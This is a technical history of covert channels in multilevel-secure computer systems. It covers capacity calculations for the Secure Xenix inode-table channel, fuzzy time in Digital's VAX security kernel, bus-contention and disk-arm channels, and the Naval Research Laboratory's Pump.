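Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) connected noninterference to information theory. He proved that if one user does not interfere with another, no information passes from the first to the second, as long as the first user's inputs are statistically independent of everybody else's. But a user can also interfere with another without passing information. In his example, three users can flip a single switch, and one of them, the receiver, can read it. The sender interferes with the receiver by flipping the switch. But if the third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times between readings, and the receiver cannot find out which, the switch's position reveals nothing about the sender. If the third user makes an even number of flips 90 percent of the time, the channel carries about half a bit per reading.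 Noninterference is therefore a cautious test, since it rejects a system that leaks only when the other users are quiet or predictable.

Gligor thought noninterference suited small, isolated programs better than kernels with many shared variables. Proving it by hand for a large TCB was impractical, and no tools for proving it existed in 1993. Developers of the seL4 kernel later produced machine-checked proofs of a property of this kind.

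### Potential and real channels

Both the matrix and flow analysis produce a list of potential channels, some of which no program could use. Secure Xenix kept a table of open files that all programs shared. A sender could fill the last free slot by creating or opening a file, and a receiver that then tried to open a file would get an error. The system call *fork*, which makes a copy of a running program, also changes the table and therefore appeared on the list. But *fork* only increases the count of programs using slots that are already full, so the receiver would notice nothing.

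Other potential channels fail because their conditions never hold. For example, the calls for reading and writing a file shared one internal function, and an analysis of that function alone found flows that only writing could trigger, so no program could exploit them by reading. To show that a channel is real, the analyst has to describe a sequence of calls that sends a bit. Jingsha He and Gligor left this to people, because no program can do it in every case. The task amounts to the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

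Working out the sequence also prevents serious measurement errors. Shieh lists a call that changes a file's size, which took 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink one. Only shrinking frees disk space, which a receiver could detect by checking how much is free. An analyst who used the call's fastest time would overestimate its speed in this channel about a thousandfold.

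### The capacity of the inode-table channel

Unix keeps a record called an inode for each file, and Secure Xenix held the inodes of files in use in a table of limited size. A sender could leak data by filling or not filling the last slot, and a receiver could read it by checking whether it could open a file. Gligor's manual reports measurements of this channel on an IBM PS/2 Model 80 personal computer.

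The calculation assumes that no other programs are running and that the sender and receiver lose no time synchronising. Real conditions would be worse for a spy, but a developer cannot rely on other users to supply noise. Opening a file took 12 milliseconds, whether or not it succeeded, and closing one took 0.2 milliseconds. Each bit also required two switches between the programs, which took 3 milliseconds each.

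A full table stands for a 1 and a free slot for a 0. The time to send a bit depends on the previous one, since the sender may find the table already in the right state:

| Previous bit | Next bit | What the programs do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The receiver tries to open a file and fails | 18 ms |
| 1 | 0 | The sender closes a file; the receiver opens one and closes it again | 18.4 ms |
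| 0 | 0 | The receiver opens a file and closes it again | 18.2 ms |
| 0 | 1 | The sender opens a file; the receiver tries to open one and fails | 30 ms |

Millen's 1989 method adapts Claude Shannon's theory of communication to find the capacity by counting messages. If a sender can choose among a million messages in a given time, the choice conveys about 20 bits, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. The capacity is therefore the rate at which the logarithm of the number of possible messages grows with time.

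Let F(t) be the number of messages that take exactly t milliseconds when the table starts full, and S(t) the number when it starts with a free slot. A message that starts with the table full must begin with a 1, which takes 18 milliseconds and leaves the table full, or with a 0, which takes 18.4 and leaves a slot free. The same reasoning applies when a slot is free, so:

F(t) = F(t − 18) + S(t − 18.4)

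S(t) = S(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30)

Over long periods, both numbers grow by the same factor x every millisecond, so F(t) is close to A·x^t and S(t) to B·x^t, where A and B are constants. Substituting these expressions and dividing by x^t gives:

A(1 − x^−18) = B·x^−18.4

B(1 − x^−18.2) = A·x^−30

Multiplying the two equations together eliminates A and B:

(1 − x^−18)(1 − x^−18.2) = x^−48.4

The solution is x = 1.0336, so the number of possible messages grows by about 3.4 percent per millisecond and doubles every 21 milliseconds. Each doubling adds one bit. The capacity is therefore log2 x, which is 0.0476 bits per millisecond, or about 47.6 bits per second. (The manual gives x as 1.00336, a misprint that would make the channel ten times slower.)

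At that rate, the 64-bit session key in Gligor's earlier example would leak in 1.3 seconds, and one of his satellite images in about 12 hours. The channel's bandwidth falls between the Orange Book's figures of 1 and 100 bits per second. Under the rules Loepere gives for Multics, the developers would have had to remove a channel this fast, slow it down or audit it.

The figure is an upper limit, and a real program might not get near it. Shieh reports that in many tests of this type of channel, which works by exhausting a resource, the test program leaked nothing. Once the resource ran out, the whole system slowed so much that no bit could cross within a second.

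### A simpler formula and where it fails

Tsai and Gligor had published an easier method in 1988. It assumes that the sender uses 0s and 1s equally often and that every transition is equally common, so the analyst only has to average the four transition times. For the inode table, the average is 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47.3 bits per second, which is within 1 percent of Millen's result.

The two methods differ more when one bit takes much longer to send than the other, because a sender trying to maximize speed will use the slow bit less. Secure Xenix had such a channel in its upgraded directories, which are classified higher than the directories that contain them. A secret-level Trojan horse could put a file in an upgraded directory or leave it empty. An unclassified program could then try to remove the directory, which Unix allows only if it is empty. A successful removal took 180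 milliseconds and a failed attempt took 3,020 milliseconds, probably because the developers had added a three-second delay.

Gligor's manual gives the capacity of this channel as 0.512 bits per second by Millen's method and 0.572 by the simpler one. Millen's method gives the maximum rate, so its result cannot be lower than that of the simpler formula, which describes just one way of using the channel. The manual correctly solves the equation to get x = 1.000516, but makes an error in the last step. Log2 of that number gives 0.744 bits per second, not 0.512. The true capacity is therefore 30 percent higher than the simpler formula's result, and a sender reaches it by using about four 0s for every 1.

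Averaging makes a delay on one of the two bits look more effective than it is, which matters most to a developer deciding how long a delay to add. If a failed removal took 30 seconds instead of three, the simpler formula would give a rate of 0.066 bits per second. That is below the Orange Book's threshold of 0.1, so the channel would no longer need auditing. Millen's method would give 0.15, still above the threshold.

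### Sending more at once

Some channels do not fit Millen's model in its simple form because the sender has more than two possible signals. Unix, for example, numbered new processes (running programs) in order. A receiver could create two processes and tell from the gap between their numbers how many the sender had created in between. Gligor puts this channel's rate at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems.

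Shieh worked out how many bits a sender should pack into each gap. Three bits need up to seven new processes, and four need up to 15, so the time spent creating them soon outweighs the benefit of the extra bits. If the fixed time for each exchange is 50 times the time needed to create a process, his formula gives the highest rate at four or five bits, which roughly triples the rate. The gain would have been smaller on Secure Xenix, where creating a process took 2.5 milliseconds, nearly as long as switching between programs.

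A sender can also combine different channels, a technique known as aggregation. In serial aggregation, the sender sets several variables before handing over to the receiver, which spreads the switching time over several bits. Gligor suggests estimating the effect by setting the switching time to zero. For the inode table, this raises the capacity from 47.6 to about 67 bits per second.

In parallel aggregation, the programs use several variables at the same time. On a machine with many processors, several pairs of senders and receivers can run at once, and their rates add up. Shieh shows that even a machine with one processor allows a limited form of this. When a program on Secure Xenix asked to create a file, the system checked for a free inode, then for a lock on the file, then for a slot in the file table. The request could fail at any of the three checks or pass them all, so a single call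 had four possible results and could convey two bits. If each call takes the same time, the three checks together give only twice the rate of one channel, because the later checks happen only if the earlier ones succeed.

The Orange Book applied its bandwidth figures to each channel separately and neither required nor recommended adding up the channels' bandwidths. A developer could therefore meet the guideline by slowing 20 channels to just under 1 bit per second each, even though the system might still leak almost 20 bits per second in total.

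### Remedies and their costs

The most thorough remedy is to stop sharing the resource. If every user has a fixed share of the disk and the shares add up to no more than the whole, no user can detect that another's share is full. Dividing memory this way is wasteful, but Gligor found that the names of the objects Unix programs use to communicate could be divided by level with little loss of speed.

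Removing the feature that causes the leak is sometimes harder. Multics let users delete a directory that still contained files, so it had no upgraded-directory channel. Unix could not do the same without breaking programs that relied on its existing rule.

Delays work best on channels that exhaust a resource. The developer delays the error that a program gets when the resource has run out, which ordinary users rarely see. Loepere sets three conditions: the delay must cover every case that a sender could use, those cases must be rare, and the delay must not slow the rest of the system.

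The first condition is hard to meet. Gligor traces one inode variable in Unix that programs could reach through five different system calls, several of them by more than one path through the code. A delay in the lower-level code where the paths meet covers them all, but it has to be long enough for the fastest call, so it slows the others more than necessary. A delay in the higher-level code can suit each call, but it may not be possible to tell there which resource has run out, because the file table and the inode table return the same error. Millen describes a cruder solution, a setting that adds a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call. The administrator can use it to make the leak rate as low as they like, but it slows every program on the machine.

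Hiding the error message only turns the storage channel into a timing channel. As He and Gligor point out, a failed request usually takes a different amount of time from a successful one, so a receiver with a clock can still tell them apart.

Delays are a poor remedy for channels such as process numbers, because programs create processes all the time. The developer can instead make the system choose new numbers at random, which adds almost no overhead and can make the channel negligibly slow if there are enough numbers to choose from. The designers of a kernel for VAX computers likewise made its clocks slightly random. Another way to add noise is to run extra programs that change shared variables at random. Gligor reports that this can cut the rate of a typical channel by up to 75 percent, which makes a leak take at most four times as long, but the extra programs also slow down everyone else's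 work.

### Why audit logs mislead

Auditing works for some channels. In Loepere's example, a user who finds the disk full rarely asks for more space straight away, so a long run of failed requests in the log looks suspicious. Auditing is impractical for the paging channel that Mullen demonstrated on Multics, because programs fetch pages from disk so often that logging every fetch would slow the system badly and still not distinguish a spy from an ordinary user.

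On Unix, a single system call often serves many purposes. Creating a file can change a shared variable, detect a change in one or do neither, depending on whether the file already exists and how full the system's tables are. The standard audit records of the time showed the user, the file, the call and whether it succeeded, but not the variables involved. An auditor could therefore see that someone had created a file, but not whether that person was sending a bit, receiving one or just saving a document.

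Two programs can also disguise a leak by spreading it over two channels. For example, the receiver might read an inode-table error as a 1 and a file-table error as a 0. The order of the errors then carries the message, but an auditor who looks at each channel separately sees an unbroken string of errors, which appears to carry no information.

Shieh and Gligor (1990) argued that audit systems that met only the Orange Book's minimum requirements would miss many uses of covert channels. They described an audit tool built for Secure Xenix, which had been in operation since July 1989. Gligor's manual recommends recording the variables that each successful call affected. Even then, the auditor cannot recover what leaked if the sender encrypted it first.

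Shieh later proposed a calculation to separate leaks from noise. The auditor counts the 0s and 1s in a suspected transmission to estimate how unpredictable they are. A string of nearly identical bits conveys little, so the auditor can ignore it. The system reports any transmission with an estimated rate above 0.1 bits per second. The method assumes that each bit is independent of the ones before it, so it can easily overestimate how much a string conveys. For example, it gives the highest possible score to a string that alternates between 0 and 1, which conveys nothing.

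None of this helps much with timing channels in hardware, some of which Gligor thought impractical to audit. The time to read a variable depends on whether it is in memory or on disk, and He and Gligor note that the source code does not show which. They considered such channels noisy and hard to use, but usually faster than those in software. As a B2 system, Secure Xenix did not have to be searched for timing channels.

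## Hiding accurate time from programs in the VAX security kernel

A developer aiming for class A1, the highest in the Orange Book, had to search for timing channels. Digital Equipment Corporation set out to meet this requirement in the 1980s with a security kernel for its VAX computers. The hardware contained a channel that could carry more than 1,000 bits per second, whatever access rules the kernel enforced. Digital's engineers responded by introducing inaccuracy into every clock that a program could read. They then measured how fast their own test programs could still leak data, and an outside researcher disputed what the measurement showed.

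### One computer made to look like several

Steven Lipner, who had warned about timing in his reply to Lampson, joined Digital in 1981. He and his colleague Paul Karger thought of the kernel that year at a Mexican restaurant in Palo Alto, as Lipner recalls in *A Passing* (2010), IEEE's tribute to Karger. Karger spent three years designing the kernel and prototyping its lowest layers.

*A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) explains why Digital chose an unusual design for its secure kernel, which made one VAX look like several. Each of these virtual machines ran its own copy of Digital's operating system, VMS, or of its version of Unix, with few modifications. Digital's customers ran programs written for VMS, and a conventional secure kernel would have needed an emulator to run them. Writing the emulator would have cost about as much as writing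 VMS itself, and Digital would have had to update it whenever VMS changed and write another for Unix programs. The engineers imitated the bare hardware instead because its interface was simpler and changed less often.

Each virtual machine had a classification. The kernel enforced access rules between whole virtual machines and whole virtual disks, and left files and individual programs to the operating system inside each virtual machine. An intruder who took over that operating system would control only that virtual machine, and could at worst affect others that shared disks with it.

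The VAX was not designed to run virtual machines. Some of its instructions revealed the privileged state of the processor without alerting the kernel, so the engineers changed the microcode to make those instructions transfer control to the kernel when a virtual machine used them. VMS also used all four of the VAX's privilege levels, which left none for the kernel. The engineers therefore ran the two most privileged levels of each virtual machine in a single real level and reserved the most privileged real level for the kernel. This did not weaken the security of VMS, because VMS already allowed any program in its second most privileged level to move up to the first.

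By 1990, all development of the kernel took place in virtual machines running on the kernel itself. About 40 engineers and managers used it on a typical day. As far as Karger and colleagues knew, no earlier security kernel had supported its own development team. The National Computer Security Center was analysing the design, and Digital was writing the formal specification and proofs required for an A1 rating.

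Digital cancelled the project when the kernel was about to enter formal evaluation. Before the cancellation, the developers had described the market for A1 systems as limited and stressed that Digital was making no commitment to sell the kernel. Because they wrote this beforehand, it does not establish why the company stopped. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) includes the reasons for the cancellation among the project's lessons.

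### The bus-contention channel

When a computer has several processors, they usually reach main memory over a shared set of wires called a bus. If two processors need the bus at the same time, one has to wait. These delays can carry a message between a secret program on one processor and an unclassified program on another.

James Gray of the US Naval Research Laboratory describes the simplest way to use the channel in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* (1993). The Trojan horse and the receiver divide time into one-millisecond intervals. The Trojan horse sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests for a whole interval and a 0 by making none. The receiver makes requests constantly and counts how many the memory completes in each interval. A low count is a 1 and a normal count is a 0, so the channel carries 1,000 bits per second. Gray assumed the worst case, in which no other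 processor is using the bus. Wei-Ming Hu, the Digital engineer who first described the channel, said a higher rate was achievable.

Neither program breaks the access rules. The receiver never reads a secret location in memory, and both programs use only memory that the kernel has assigned to them. For speed, the kernel checks a program's right to an area of memory once, and the hardware then handles each access without involving the kernel.

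At 1,000 bits per second, the 64-bit session key in Gligor's example would leak in 64 milliseconds, and one of his satellite images would leak in 35 minutes. That rate is ten times the Orange Book's threshold for high bandwidth and about 20 times the capacity of the inode-table channel in Secure Xenix.

Digital could have closed the channel by running programs of only one classification at a time, but that would have wasted processors. Redesigning the bus would also have closed it, but the project aimed to use commercial hardware with no changes except those needed for virtual machines. The engineers therefore had to let the programs keep competing for the bus and prevent the receiver from measuring the effect.

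### The disk-arm channel

Another channel on shared machines comes from the arm that moves a disk's read head. The kernel could divide one physical disk into several virtual disks, so virtual machines that could not read each other's data might still share an arm. To save time, many systems serve disk requests in the order that moves the arm least, continuing in one direction while there are requests ahead. The order depends on the arm's previous position and direction.

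Suppose the disk's tracks are numbered from the outside in, and each program owns some on both sides of track 100. One bit could cross like this:

1. The receiver reads track 100, which brings the arm there.
2. The Trojan horse reads track 90 to send a 0, or track 110 to send a 1.
3. The receiver asks for tracks 80 and 120 at the same time.
4. If the arm has just moved to track 90, track 80 is closer and comes back first. If it has moved to track 110, track 120 comes back first.

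The receiver does not need a clock because it only has to notice which answer arrives first. The channel is hard to classify because the arm's position is stored state, as in a storage channel, but the receiver detects it by observing which of two operations finishes sooner, as in a timing channel. John Wray, who also worked at Digital, argued that channels could have aspects of both.

Making the clock inaccurate does not disguise the order of two events. A more direct defence is to serve disk requests in an order that does not depend on what other virtual machines have done, though the disk arm then moves somewhat more.

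### Fuzzy time

Hu presented his defence, fuzzy time, in 1991. Hu (1992) describes it as a collection of techniques that add noise to every clock available to a program. Fuzzy time gives programs only the approximate real time, whereas Lipner's virtual time would have given each program a clock that other programs could not affect.

A program can tell the time from much more than the system clock. For instance, a disk that takes a predictable time to deliver data is a clock, and so is a terminal line that receives characters at a steady rate. The kernel therefore has to control every event that comes from outside the processor:

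1. The kernel intercepts timer signals, notices that a disk or terminal has finished an operation, and data that a device would otherwise place directly in the program's memory.
2. It holds these events until the next tick of a fuzzy clock, whose ticks come at random intervals, and then delivers everything that has accumulated.
3. It also holds requests going out to devices until a tick. Hu calls the ticks for incoming events "upticks" and those for outgoing requests "downticks".
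4. It updates the system time that programs can read only on a tick, and rounds it to the nearest tenth of a second. The kernel itself keeps time to the millisecond.

In the VAX kernel, the program received events every 20 milliseconds on average. As Gray notes, Hu also gives a range of 1 to 19 milliseconds for individual ticks, with an average of 10. The two averages are consistent if upticks and downticks alternate.

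Most obviously, the receiver on the bus-contention channel gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. The sender can try to compensate by using many levels of traffic instead of two, but the gain is small, since carrying four bits per reading requires 16 distinguishable levels and carrying eight requires 256. Hu also found that the randomness made most schemes with many levels impractical.

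The random intervals also make each reading ambiguous. Suppose a memory request takes one microsecond on a quiet bus and two on a busy one. If the receiver counts 10,000 requests between two upticks, the bus may have been quiet for 10 milliseconds or busy for 20. Each processor has an independent fuzzy clock, so the sender does not know when the receiver's ticks occur and cannot start and stop its bus traffic to match them.

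This noise matters less over longer periods. The receiver's count differs by a factor of about two depending on whether the Trojan horse keeps the bus busy or quiet for a full second, and an error of a tenth of a second cannot hide that difference. Both programs can also read the system time well enough to agree roughly on when each second begins. Fuzzy time therefore slows the channel, but on these figures at least one bit per second should still get through.

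Hiding accurate time offers less protection against the disk-arm channel. If both of the receiver's reads finish between the same two clock ticks, the kernel can deliver them together and hide their order. But if a tick falls between them, the receiver still sees which finished first. The receiver can make a tick between them more likely by choosing tracks that are far apart.

Hu reported that fuzzy time slowed the bus-contention channel to less than 10 bits per second. This was a hundredfold reduction, on hardware that Digital was already selling. The kernel's developers reported that fuzzy time used only 5 to 6 percent of processor time in tests that ran several programs at once. At 10 bits per second, a 64-bit key would still leak in about six seconds.

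### What Digital's test could show

Gray asked how Hu had arrived at the figure of 10 bits per second. Hu and Wray told him that the team had written a sending program and a receiving program, run them on the real system, and measured the speed. Gray considered this a useful test, but pointed out that it gave only a lower bound on the channel's capacity, because a better pair of programs might be much faster. Hu had presented the figure as an upper bound. Anyone relying on it would, as Gray wrote, "simply have to hope" that attackers were no cleverer than Digital's analysts.

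The figure for the inode table in Secure Xenix, by contrast, was a calculated upper limit. Digital had no calculated limit because Hu's team believed the problem was intractable, and Gray concluded the same after trying it himself.

He explains the difficulty by writing down what an analyst would have to work out. Let Z be everything the sender does on the bus over a period of *t* milliseconds, and let O be everything the receiver records in that time, which consists of its request counts and clock readings. The mutual information I(Z; O) is the number of bits that the receiver's record reveals about the sender's actions. It depends on how often the sender uses each possible pattern, so the analyst has to find the best choice:

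capacity = the limit, as *t* grows, of (1000 ÷ *t*) × the largest possible I(Z; O)

Multiplying by 1,000 converts bits per millisecond into bits per second. For a simple channel, the analyst can calculate how much information one signal carries and multiply by the number of signals. Under fuzzy time, signals are not independent, so the analyst has to consider whole histories. The chance that a tick comes in the next millisecond depends on how long ago the last one came, and the receiver's running count depends on everything the sender has done since.

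Even if the sender can only flood the bus or leave it idle in each millisecond, it has 2^100 possible patterns in a tenth of a second, or more than 10^30. That is far too many for the analyst to find the best probability for each, and a tenth of a second would still be too short to determine the long-run capacity. Gray had also simplified the problem by considering only two levels of traffic, while the best sender might use intermediate ones. He called the capacity an open research problem, so nobody had an upper bound for the channel when he wrote this paper.

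Gray found a way around the difficulty within months. *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* (Gray, June 1993) showed that the channel's capacity depends on what the analyst assumes about the environment in which the programs run. The calculation was intractable under strong assumptions, but Gray could do it under a weaker one. The weaker assumption rules out less, so the capacity he calculated is also an upper bound under the stronger ones. He calculated it for realistic machines and several settings of the fuzzy clock. This provided the kind of guarantee that Digital's test had lacked, though the bound may be well above what any attacker could achieve.

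Trostle (1993) built a mathematical model of a system with fuzzy time and found a channel of roughly 50 bits per second when upticks came every 20 milliseconds on average, as they did in the VAX kernel. That is one bit per uptick, which suggests that the random intervals hardly hindered the sender. It is also five times the limit Hu had reported. The two figures may describe different channels, because Trostle's suggested remedies include redesigning the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, and this would do little about two processors competing for a bus. His result does show that a system could meet Hu's figure on the bus and still leak much faster through another channel.

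Trostle also modelled a network of computers with fuzzy time and one computer without it. A kernel can blur only the clocks on its own machine.

Leaking Gligor's collection of 10,000 satellite images would take about 66 years at 10 bits per second and 13 years at 50, compared with eight months before fuzzy time was introduced. The difference between a tested rate and a proved bound matters most when a large secret is protected with little margin, because an attack five times as fast as the developers' own could then succeed.

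### Other costs of fuzzy time

Gray thought fuzzy time was an excellent idea, but he listed several other weaknesses. A program that controls machinery may need to know the time to within a few milliseconds, so fuzzy time may be useless to it. The measured overhead of 5 to 6 percent included processor time but not waiting. A program that reads from a disk has to wait for one tick before the request goes out and another before the answer comes in. These delays could add up for a database that makes many short reads in succession, but nobody had measured this.

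Fuzzy time also interferes with sharing that the security policy allows. The policy lets a secret program read memory that an unclassified program is writing. But the unclassified receiver could use that memory to signal each tick to the secret Trojan horse, synchronising the two again, so the kernel would have to delay these reads as well. Digital planned to add shared memory with such delays but had not done so when it cancelled the project.

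Choosing each tick at random from 18,001 possible lengths takes just over 14 random bits per tick, or more than 1,400 per second. To get that many, Digital's designers had to accept lower-quality random numbers. If a thief can work out the sequence of lengths, much of the protection disappears, even if this happens later, because the receiver can save its counts and decode them then.

### Probabilistic partitioning

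Gray proposed a different defence for the bus, which he called probabilistic partitioning, and he could calculate its effect. It adds a controller between each processor and the bus, and the controllers switch between two modes. In secure mode, each processor has a fixed turn on the bus, which goes unused if the processor does not need it. No processor can then affect another, so the channel's capacity is zero. (Some current kernels use a related idea, time partitioning, to separate programs that share a processor.) In insecure mode, the processors compete for the bus as usual.

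A central clock ticks every 10 milliseconds, and the system delivers outside events only on these ticks. At each tick, a random number generator chooses the mode for the next interval, and the security officer sets the probability of each mode. Because the ticks are regular, the receiver has an accurate clock and can synchronise with the sender, but in secure mode it has nothing to measure.

The calculation is manageable because each interval is independent of the last. If a memory request takes between one and two microseconds, the receiver can complete between 5,000 and 10,000 requests in an interval. In theory, each count could be a different signal, but Gray assumed that a real sender could control the count only well enough to send 100 different signals. The receiver gets the signal correctly in insecure mode, but in secure mode it gets the count for a fully loaded bus, whatever the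 sender does.

With the bus always in insecure mode, each interval can carry log2 100, or about 6.6 bits, which gives 664 bits per second. The rate is lower than Hu's 1,000 because the clock ticks only 100 times a second. If the system uses secure mode for part of the time, capacity falls almost exactly in proportion. The speed available to each processor falls in proportion too. For a machine with four processors, any one of which could use the whole bus if the others were idle, Gray's formulas give these results:

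| Share of intervals in insecure mode | Capacity | Most of the bus that one processor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 664 bits/s | 100% |
| 50% | 331 bits/s | 63% |
| 10% | 66 bits/s | 33% |
| 1.5% | 10 bits/s | 26% |
| 0% | 0 | 25% |

To guarantee a limit of 10 bits per second, the figure Hu had reported, the system would have to use secure mode 98.5 percent of the time, and a lone processor would lose nearly three-quarters of its access to memory. Closing the channel completely would increase that loss by only about one percentage point, so the intermediate settings are useful mainly to an owner who can tolerate dozens or hundreds of bits per second. When all the processors are busy, the bus can do as much total work as before, so the loss falls on machines with uneven loads. Gray suggested that designers could compensate with a faster bus.

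His bound also depends on an estimate of 100 signals, which he said a developer would have to determine by testing or examining the system. Even if a sender could use all 5,001 possible counts, the capacity would not quite double, so a cautious developer could assume the worst case and still have a usable bound. Digital had no comparable way to estimate how far a better pair of programs might exceed its test result.

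Probabilistic partitioning needs special hardware, which Hu had explicitly ruled out. It also protects only the bus, so every other channel needs its own defence, whereas fuzzy time slows any channel that relies on a clock. Gray suggested combining the two methods when neither was enough alone, for example if a system had to provide a fairly accurate clock and also keep every channel below 10 bits per second.

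Fuzzy time attracted new interest when cloud providers began running different customers' virtual machines on the same processors. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, considered it for Xen, a widely used program for running virtual machines. They were concerned that a hostile customer could learn another's secrets by timing a shared cache, without any Trojan horse. The processors have a counter that advances with every cycle, usually billions of times a second, and a program can read it directly. A kernel that only delays signals from outside devices would therefore leave the program with a far better clock than any Hu had to hide.

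## Separate machines and a one-way link: the Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

The channels in the VAX kernel existed because programs of different classifications shared a bus, a disk arm or some other part of one machine. Proctor and Neumann's plan would give each classification its own processors, joined into one system by a few simple trusted devices. This would end most of the sharing and remove the channels inside the processors, but the links between them would remain. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed a device called the Pump for the link that carries data from a less classified machine to a more classified one.

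### One classification per processor

The safest arrangement is a separate set of machines for each classification, with no connection between them. It has no covert channels, but people have to carry data from one set to another or retype it. Proctor and Neumann warned that complicated manual procedures would cause accidental leaks and make deliberate ones easier. In their design, the processors stayed separate but shared disks, printers and network cables through trusted devices.

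On a shared cable, each classification would have its own frequency band, and a trusted unit would restrict each processor to its band. A busy processor could then slow traffic only on its own band. Encryption would not provide this separation, because a user who cannot read the traffic can still notice how heavy it is.

The disk drive is harder to design, because users need to read data from lower classifications. An operator would give the drive a fixed schedule of time slots. In each slot, programs at the lowest classification entitled to it would go first and those at higher classifications would get whatever time was left, so they could not delay programs below them. The drive would also return its arm to a set position before each slot ended, which would close the disk-arm channel. Nobody had built such a drive, and Proctor and Neumann were not certain that it could be free of leaks.

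Separate processors can still leak information if they share a network. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, described a leak in a token ring, a network in which machines pass a token around a circle and may send only while holding it. Suppose the ring has one low, one medium and one high machine. If nobody sends anything, the token returns to the low machine after three hops. If the medium machine sends a message to the high one, which the rules allow, the message first travels all the way round, and the token takes six hops to return. The low machine can detect the message by timing the token. At one millisecond per hop, with no other traffic, this channel could carry about 230 bits per second.

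### Why acknowledgements leak

Most applications only need to read lower data, but some need a low machine to send data up and confirm that it has arrived. The access rules allow the data to go up. Without replies from the high machine, however, the low machine cannot detect whether a message was lost, whether there was room to store it or whether the high machine has crashed. But a Trojan horse on the high machine can use those replies to send data down. Proctor and Neumann concluded that a practical system apparently could not send data up reliably without a covert channel.

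In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) worked out how fast this channel could be. They began with an ordinary link, which has a buffer between the two machines and acknowledges each message once it is in the buffer. While the buffer has space, the acknowledgement always takes the same time, so its timing carries no information. But the Trojan horse can stop accepting messages until the buffer fills. The next message can then enter only when the high machine removes one, so the Trojan horse controls when the low machine gets its acknowledgement. A quick acknowledgement can stand for a 0, and one that takes twice as long can stand for a 1.

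If the quickest acknowledgement takes one millisecond, these two signals give a capacity of 694 bits per second, by Millen's method of counting messages. Using longer delays as signals too raises the limit to 1,000 bits per second, about the speed of the bus-contention channel in the VAX. An administrator could reduce this to 1 bit per second by making every acknowledgement take at least a second, but the low machine could then send only one message per second.

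### How the Pump works

The Pump sits between the two machines and has its own buffer, with one trusted process facing the low machine and another facing the high machine. A message crosses like this:

1. The low machine sends a message and waits for an acknowledgement before sending the next.
2. The low-side process puts the message in the buffer, waits for a random time and then acknowledges it.
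3. The high-side process passes the message on and deletes it from the buffer once the high machine has acknowledged it.
4. The Pump notes how long the high machine took and updates a moving average of its recent response times.
5. The Pump adjusts the random delays so that the low machine waits, on average, about as long as the high machine has been taking.

The low machine therefore sends messages about as fast as the high machine accepts them, and the buffer rarely fills. If a Trojan horse slows the high machine to fill the buffer, it also raises the moving average, which slows the low machine too.

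For example, suppose the high machine has been taking 20 milliseconds per message and the Pump needs 1 millisecond to answer. If the buffer never fills, the Pump adds a random delay averaging 19 milliseconds. Kang and Moskowitz drew the delays from an exponential distribution, which makes short delays the most common but sets no maximum. If the delays were instead spread evenly between 0 and 38 milliseconds, any longer wait would have to come from the high side, and the Trojan horse could use such waits as a signal without noise.

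An acknowledgement from the Pump means that the Pump has the message and will deliver it, even if the high machine has not received it yet. If the Pump numbers the messages and keeps its buffer in permanent storage, it can recover from a crash without losing or duplicating messages.

### What the Pump costs and what it leaks

Without a Trojan horse, the Pump causes almost no loss of speed, because the low machine could not have outpaced the high one for long anyway. Adding noise to a channel often slows honest use far more. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a database in which an update to a low record goes through only if every user with a copy votes to accept it, so a high Trojan horse can send a bit by voting yes or no. The system can hide the Trojan horse's vote by making users refuse at random. With 15 users who each refuse 10 percent of the time, the capacity falls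 from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and an honest update takes about five attempts. At 30 percent, the capacity falls to about 0.005 bits, but an honest update takes about 210 attempts.

Kang and Moskowitz calculated that the Pump's covert channel capacity is at most the ordinary link's capacity divided by the number of messages the buffer can hold. This assumes the moving average covers at least as many messages as the buffer. If the ordinary link could leak 1,000 bits per second, a buffer of 100 messages would reduce the limit to 10 bits per second, and a buffer of 10,000 to 0.1. But with the larger buffer, the Pump would take thousands of messages to adjust to a real change in the high machine's workload.

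They based the limit on three possible attacks. In one, the Trojan horse answers quickly for a while to bring the average down, stalls to fill the buffer, sends one signal and starts again. This cycle takes so long that the rate falls below the limit. In another, it tries to send several signals after each stall, but the stall has raised the average, so the low machine refills the buffer slowly and the signals are slow and noisy.

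In the last attack, the Trojan horse raises and lowers the average instead of using the buffer, and the low machine infers from its waiting times whether the average is high or low. Kang and Moskowitz believed that their limit still held in this case but did not prove it. They considered only two speeds, and a receiver that timed a long run of acknowledgements might distinguish more. The limit is therefore weaker evidence than the calculated capacity of the inode-table channel. In *Discussion of a statistical channel*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) reported that a new type of covert channel had arisen when they designed a system around the Pump, and asked experts in statistics and information theory for help with it.

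*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to networks, where the Pump also had to share capacity fairly and withstand attempts to block other users' messages.

### A version with an exact limit

Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, considered the Pump very hard to analyse. With their alternative, the Quantized Pump, the owner first chooses an acceptable leak rate. The high side of the device sends the low side exactly one bit at fixed intervals, to raise or lower the speed at which the low side accepts data. Nothing else crosses from high to low. If the interval is ten seconds, a Trojan horse can leak at most 0.1 bits per second.

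This limit requires extra memory, because if the high machine suddenly stops accepting data, the low side finds out only one bit at a time, and the buffer has to hold everything the low side sends before it stops. Ogurtsov and colleagues compared three rules for slowing down, which trade memory against throughput. The table gives their throughput figures relative to an ordinary buffered link. The buffer sizes follow from their formulas for a link with a top speed of 1 megabyte per second, an interval of ten seconds and steps of 10 kilobytes per second.

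| What the low side does when told to slow down | Throughput | Largest buffer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slows by one step | 100% | 505 megabytes |
| Slows by twice as much as the last time | 90% | 57 megabytes |
| Stops | 45% | 10 megabytes |

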